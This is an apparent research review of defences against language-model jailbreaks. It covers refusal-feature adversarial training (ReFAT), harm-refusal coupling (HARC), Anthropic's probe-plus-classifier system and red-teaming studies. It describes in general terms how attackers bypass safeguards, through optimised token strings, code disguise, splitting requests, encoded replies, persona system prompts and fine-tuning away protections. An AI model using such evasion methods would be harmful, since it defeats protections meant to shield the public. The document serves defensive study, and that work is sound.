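Each term is an average over training examples, and p is the probability of erasing the feature. Because training changes the activations, the method recomputes the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs with nothing erased.

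Yu and colleagues argue that this change is close to the worst possible one. They compared the refusal feature with 99 random directions of equal length, and the features from the last few layers ranked near the top for damage. But this is weak evidence, because random directions are rarely close to the most damaging one. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with the most damaging direction, and the best of 99 reaches only about 0.04. If the model responds roughly linearly to small changes, a direction almost perpendicular to the most damaging one could still do more damage than all 99.

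The training results are better evidence. Yu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests and attacked them with 400 other harmful requests. The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with continuous adversarial training, which uses gradients instead of a harm direction to find damaging changes to the numbers that represent the input tokens. The attack columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

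| Model | Training | Gradient search over tokens | Rewriting | Feature erased | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| | Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| | Continuous adversarial | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| | Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
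| | Continuous adversarial | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B | Original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| | Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 88.4 |
| | Continuous adversarial | 14.9 | 14.8 | 64.4 | 87.9 |
| | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.75 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

Ordinary refusal training didn't make Llama harder to attack, so the data alone can't explain ReFAT's gains. Using the known harm direction helped, although continuous adversarial training, which doesn't use one, did about as well against gradient search. ReFAT's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation, with about 1.5 runs of the model and one gradient computation per training step, compared with 11 of each for continuous adversarial training.

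The increase in wrongly refused requests looks small, but this test was easy. The training data included 150 examples from XSTest, and the test used 100 other questions from the same set, which repeats a few types of question.

The four prompt attacks (the two in the table, a genetic algorithm and human-written templates) ran with their default settings. The closest thing to an adaptive attack was erasing the refusal feature, which the models had been trained against. An attacker who knew about ReFAT would look for another change that prevents refusal. There may be several, since Wollschläger and colleagues found independent refusal directions within one model. Some optimised token strings still worked on the trained Llama by getting it to reply in Italian or slangy English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal feature doesn't cover such language because they computed it from ordinary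 English instructions.

### Tying harm to refusal

ReFAT trains a model to refuse without its usual signal, whereas *HARC* ("harmfulness and refusal coupling") tries to make that signal more effective. Some jailbreaks suppress only the harmfulness reading or only the refusal reading. If training made the two rise together, an attacker would have to suppress both.

The harm reading, p_harm, is the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the instruction. The refusal reading, p_ref, uses the refusal direction and the activation just before the reply. The losses are

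harmful prompt: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)
harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref),

where m is a target level. If m is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training raises the refusal reading. The same losses apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. A further term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and another penalises any change in its replies to harmless ones.

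The formula doesn't link the two readings directly, because training can reduce each term separately. According to the paper, the coupling develops indirectly as the method recomputes the directions every 200 steps. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the layers that the losses targeted.

The main experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B against four attacks: rewriting by another model, persuasion, nested fictional scenes and code disguise. All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns give the share of acceptable requests that the model refused in XSTest and another test, CoCoNot.

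| Model | Training | Average attack success | Code disguise success | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| | Refusal examples only | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| | Preference training | 6.7 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 22.1 |
| | *HARC* | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| | Refusal examples only | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
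| | Preference training | 32.4 | 39.7 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| | *HARC* | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so the last two columns matter as much as the attack rates. Another defence, RepBend, cut average attack success on Qwen to 1.9 per cent, but the model then refused every acceptable request in both tests. *HARC* achieved large gains with few wrong refusals. It used the same training data as the version with refusal examples only, so the data can't explain the difference between them. But that version also lacked the penalty on changing harmless replies, so the low rate of wrong refusals may be due to the penalty rather than the directions.

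Prompts that use the code disguise hardly register on either direction, and *HARC* explains that its coupling loss can only amplify a signal that is already there. Training reduced the success rate of this attack only from 35 to 29 per cent on Llama and from 41.7 to 34 per cent on Qwen. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the code disguise still worked on 24.2 per cent of requests after training, down from 68.8, while the other three attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

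*HARC* has not been tested against attackers who know what it couples, and the paper says such tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. When an attacker could retrain the model, about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the safeguard. The paper attributes this to the safeguard altering only a small part of the activations, which preserves the model's other abilities but also makes it easier to remove.

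### A probe in front of a larger classifier

The third approach leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds detectors around it. Anthropic calls its detectors Constitutional Classifiers because their training data comes from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but attackers found two general ways around it. They could split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless without the prompt, which the reply classifier did not receive.

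Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the second version, which Anthropic announced in January. It judges each reply together with the prompt, in two stages. A linear probe reads the chatbot's activations while it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines their scores:

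final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

The probe has to raise an alarm partway through a reply, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that beginning as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weight the error at each position t by

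wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …),

where zₜ is the averaged score. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The probe can score the innocent opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes a confident false alarm very costly.

To test the complete system, red-teamers, people paid to look for attacks, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found one, after 30 hours, and no attack that met this standard on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues tested three other designs in a similar way:

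| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

### What the internal signal contributed

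The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. It reuses activations that the chatbot computes anyway, and the system with the probe needs about an eighth as much computation as the two-stage system without one. The table provides much weaker evidence on whether the probe improved security. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities were found independently, there would be about a 48 per cent chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments to red-teamers changed between some of the tests.

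Context may explain an earlier improvement. Replacing the separate classifiers with a single one given both the prompt and the reply roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities, without using any internal signal. Even this comparison is based on only 13 vulnerabilities against 2.

The table also doesn't show that the probe reduced refusals, because the system without it refused slightly less traffic. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent fall in refusals from the published figure of 0.38 per cent for the original system. Compared with the first design in the table, the fall is about a third. Anthropic also describes the new system's rate of 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts refusals among all queries, some of which may have been harmful.

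A separate test, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, was more favorable to the internal probe. The probe was nearly as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Combining the two let through fewer attacks than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores also differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' did from each other. This suggests that the activations add information that an external classifier doesn't extract from the text. But the attacks in this test were fixed, so nobody was adapting them to mislead the probe.

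Anthropic claims that attackers find it "much harder" to manipulate internal representations than the final output, but the experiments in the paper don't test this directly. Liu and colleagues attacked harm probes directly and often defeated them. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and has far better training data, so it may be harder to defeat. The red-teaming is encouraging, but it tested the probe and the second classifier together.

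The probe's performance also depends on careful training, not just on a harm direction already present in the model. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on labels from a full classifier, which was fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 on synthetic conversations about weapons. Without the averaging and weighting, the probe missed many more attacks, even though it used the same activations.

The system's rules also cover only mass-casualty weapons. Its success is therefore evidence that developers can build a strong detector for one well-described kind of harm, but not that a general concept of harm is robust.

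### Understanding and effort

In a public jailbreaking competition that Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute helped run, more capable models were only slightly more robust. The large gains came from companies that invested in separate classifiers and extra training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies says that people once expected greater capability to make models robust, but that it hasn't been the main source of progress. If a good grasp of harm made a model easy to protect, more capable models should have become much harder to jailbreak even without the extra work.

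Davies compares models by how long his team needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that extracts accurate harmful information across many requests. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about 10 minutes to over seven hours. He calls the measure rough, and the 10-minute figure came from an attack that was already public. His team has still jailbroken every model it has tested.

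Another of Davies's comparisons is more revealing because it involves only one model. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak the model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. A generally robust concept of harm would have protected against both. He attributes the difference to the company's investment in that narrow category.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size under more controlled conditions in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, including spotting spam, judging film reviews and deciding which of two words is longer. The attacks added optimised tokens to the text.

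Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. When the task was classifying film reviews, attacks succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computation. Any robustness advantage they started with persisted but didn't grow. They were also more robust to slight changes in the attack. After training against strings at the end of a text, larger models resisted strings inserted 90 per cent of the way through better than small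 ones did, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

For a model of a given size, attackers had the advantage. When the developer doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could succeed just as often by less than doubling theirs. But the balance shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues.

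One of the six tasks used people's judgements about which chatbot replies were less harmful. Even without an attack, the smallest and largest models got only about 59 to 71 per cent of these right, compared with 98 per cent or more on spam, so harmfulness was harder to learn than spam in this study. The results don't show which concept is more robust, because the attacks differed in strength between tasks. But adversarial training also helps with judgements that have nothing to do with harm, so its success doesn't require a special kind of concept.

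### Why early success may mislead

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that work on language models could repeat a pattern from image research, where many promising defences failed. They count more than 50 published defences, mostly for image classifiers, that later researchers broke with attacks adapted to them. Many of those defences had seemed robust only because their designers tested them badly.

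Faulty tests of a defence are harder to detect with language models than with image classifiers. Image researchers could check a test by removing the limit on pixel changes. An attacker who can replace a cat with a dog should always be able to change the label, so if the defence still appeared to work, the test was faulty. Automatic text attacks often fail even without any limit, and people find jailbreaks that these attacks miss. A low success rate may therefore result from a weak attack as easily as from a strong defence.

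Schwinn and colleagues also doubt that outside researchers will expose flawed defences as they did for image classifiers. Attacking a large language model takes much more computation and human effort, so few researchers have the means or the incentive to re-test someone else's defence. This is a serious concern for ReFAT and *HARC*, whose results come mostly from standard attacks. It applies less to Anthropic's system because its testers kept changing their approach, although they too could have missed something.

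A defence can also fail when the attack stays the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues prepared jailbreak prompts for models that had no special instructions. They then tried the same prompts on the same models with an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. These system prompts described personalities and were not meant to affect safety.

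Describing at least one of the personalities in the system prompt made the attack more successful in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. A conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2 to 58 per cent, but one of the personalities lowered another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54 to 2 per cent. Practical roles had similar effects on Llama-2-13B, where "philosophy tutor" raised the success rate by 50 percentage points and "performance engineer" lowered it by 10.

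Park and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-2-13B to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, using activations just before the reply. Across six conditions (five personalities and no system prompt), the average probe reading correlated strongly with attack success (r = 0.94). On practical roles that the probe hadn't been trained on, the correlation fell to 0.61. They don't claim that movement along this direction causes attacks to succeed. They also trained the probe on the outcome of the attack, not the harmfulness of the request, so a measure of harmfulness taken at the end of the instruction might have stayed stable throughout.

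The study covers seven fairly small models, most of them old by 2026, and its main tests use only 50 harmful requests, but a change from 1 successful attack to 29 still matters. The main tests of ReFAT and *HARC* don't vary the system prompt, so their attack rates may not apply to a model that a company has prompted to act as a tutor or an engineer.

### Advantages that come from the setting

These safeguards succeed partly because they can refuse when unsure or pass the case to a classifier that uses more compute, whereas an image classifier in a standard robustness test must label every picture. This advantage is separate from the concept of harm. Anthropic's probe doesn't have to decide alone, so it can be much more cautious, and it flags about a hundred times as much traffic as the complete system refuses.

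An image classifier would also benefit from being allowed to withhold an answer. In the earlier example, where "cat" led "dog" by 3, a change of about 5 brightness steps produced the wrong label. If the classifier gave no answer whenever the leading label was ahead by less than 2, the attacker would have to put "dog" ahead by 2. That means lowering the margin by 5 instead of 3, which takes about 8.3 steps. The classifier would be harder to fool even though its representation of cats is the same. However, it would also give no answer for some ordinary pictures, just as a cautious chatbot refuses some harmless requests.

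A second system can also inspect a chatbot's reply. Schwinn and colleagues point out that image researchers lacked this option, and that their early attempts to detect adversarial pictures from the input largely failed. The advantage isn't specific to harm, since a developer who wanted a chatbot never to discuss cats could check its replies the same way.

The attacker's task also differs, because someone attacking an image classifier usually needs only one wrong label, while someone seeking help with a weapon needs detailed, correct answers. Disguising a request can make those answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other.

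Requiring several answers makes success rarer still. If an attack had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting a good answer to each of Anthropic's eight questions, it would succeed on at least six about 80 per cent of the time, but on all eight only about 17 per cent. The stricter standard makes sense if the danger comes from a complete set of instructions, but it doesn't make the harm concept more robust. A cat classifier would also seem more robust if an attacker had to fool it on eight pictures with the same pattern.

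Finally, the company controls access to the model. Attackers who use a chatbot over the internet can't compute gradients through its probe, and the company can watch for suspicious patterns of requests. By contrast, researchers usually give attackers of image classifiers full access to the network. Davies reports much less progress on language models whose parameters attackers can change.
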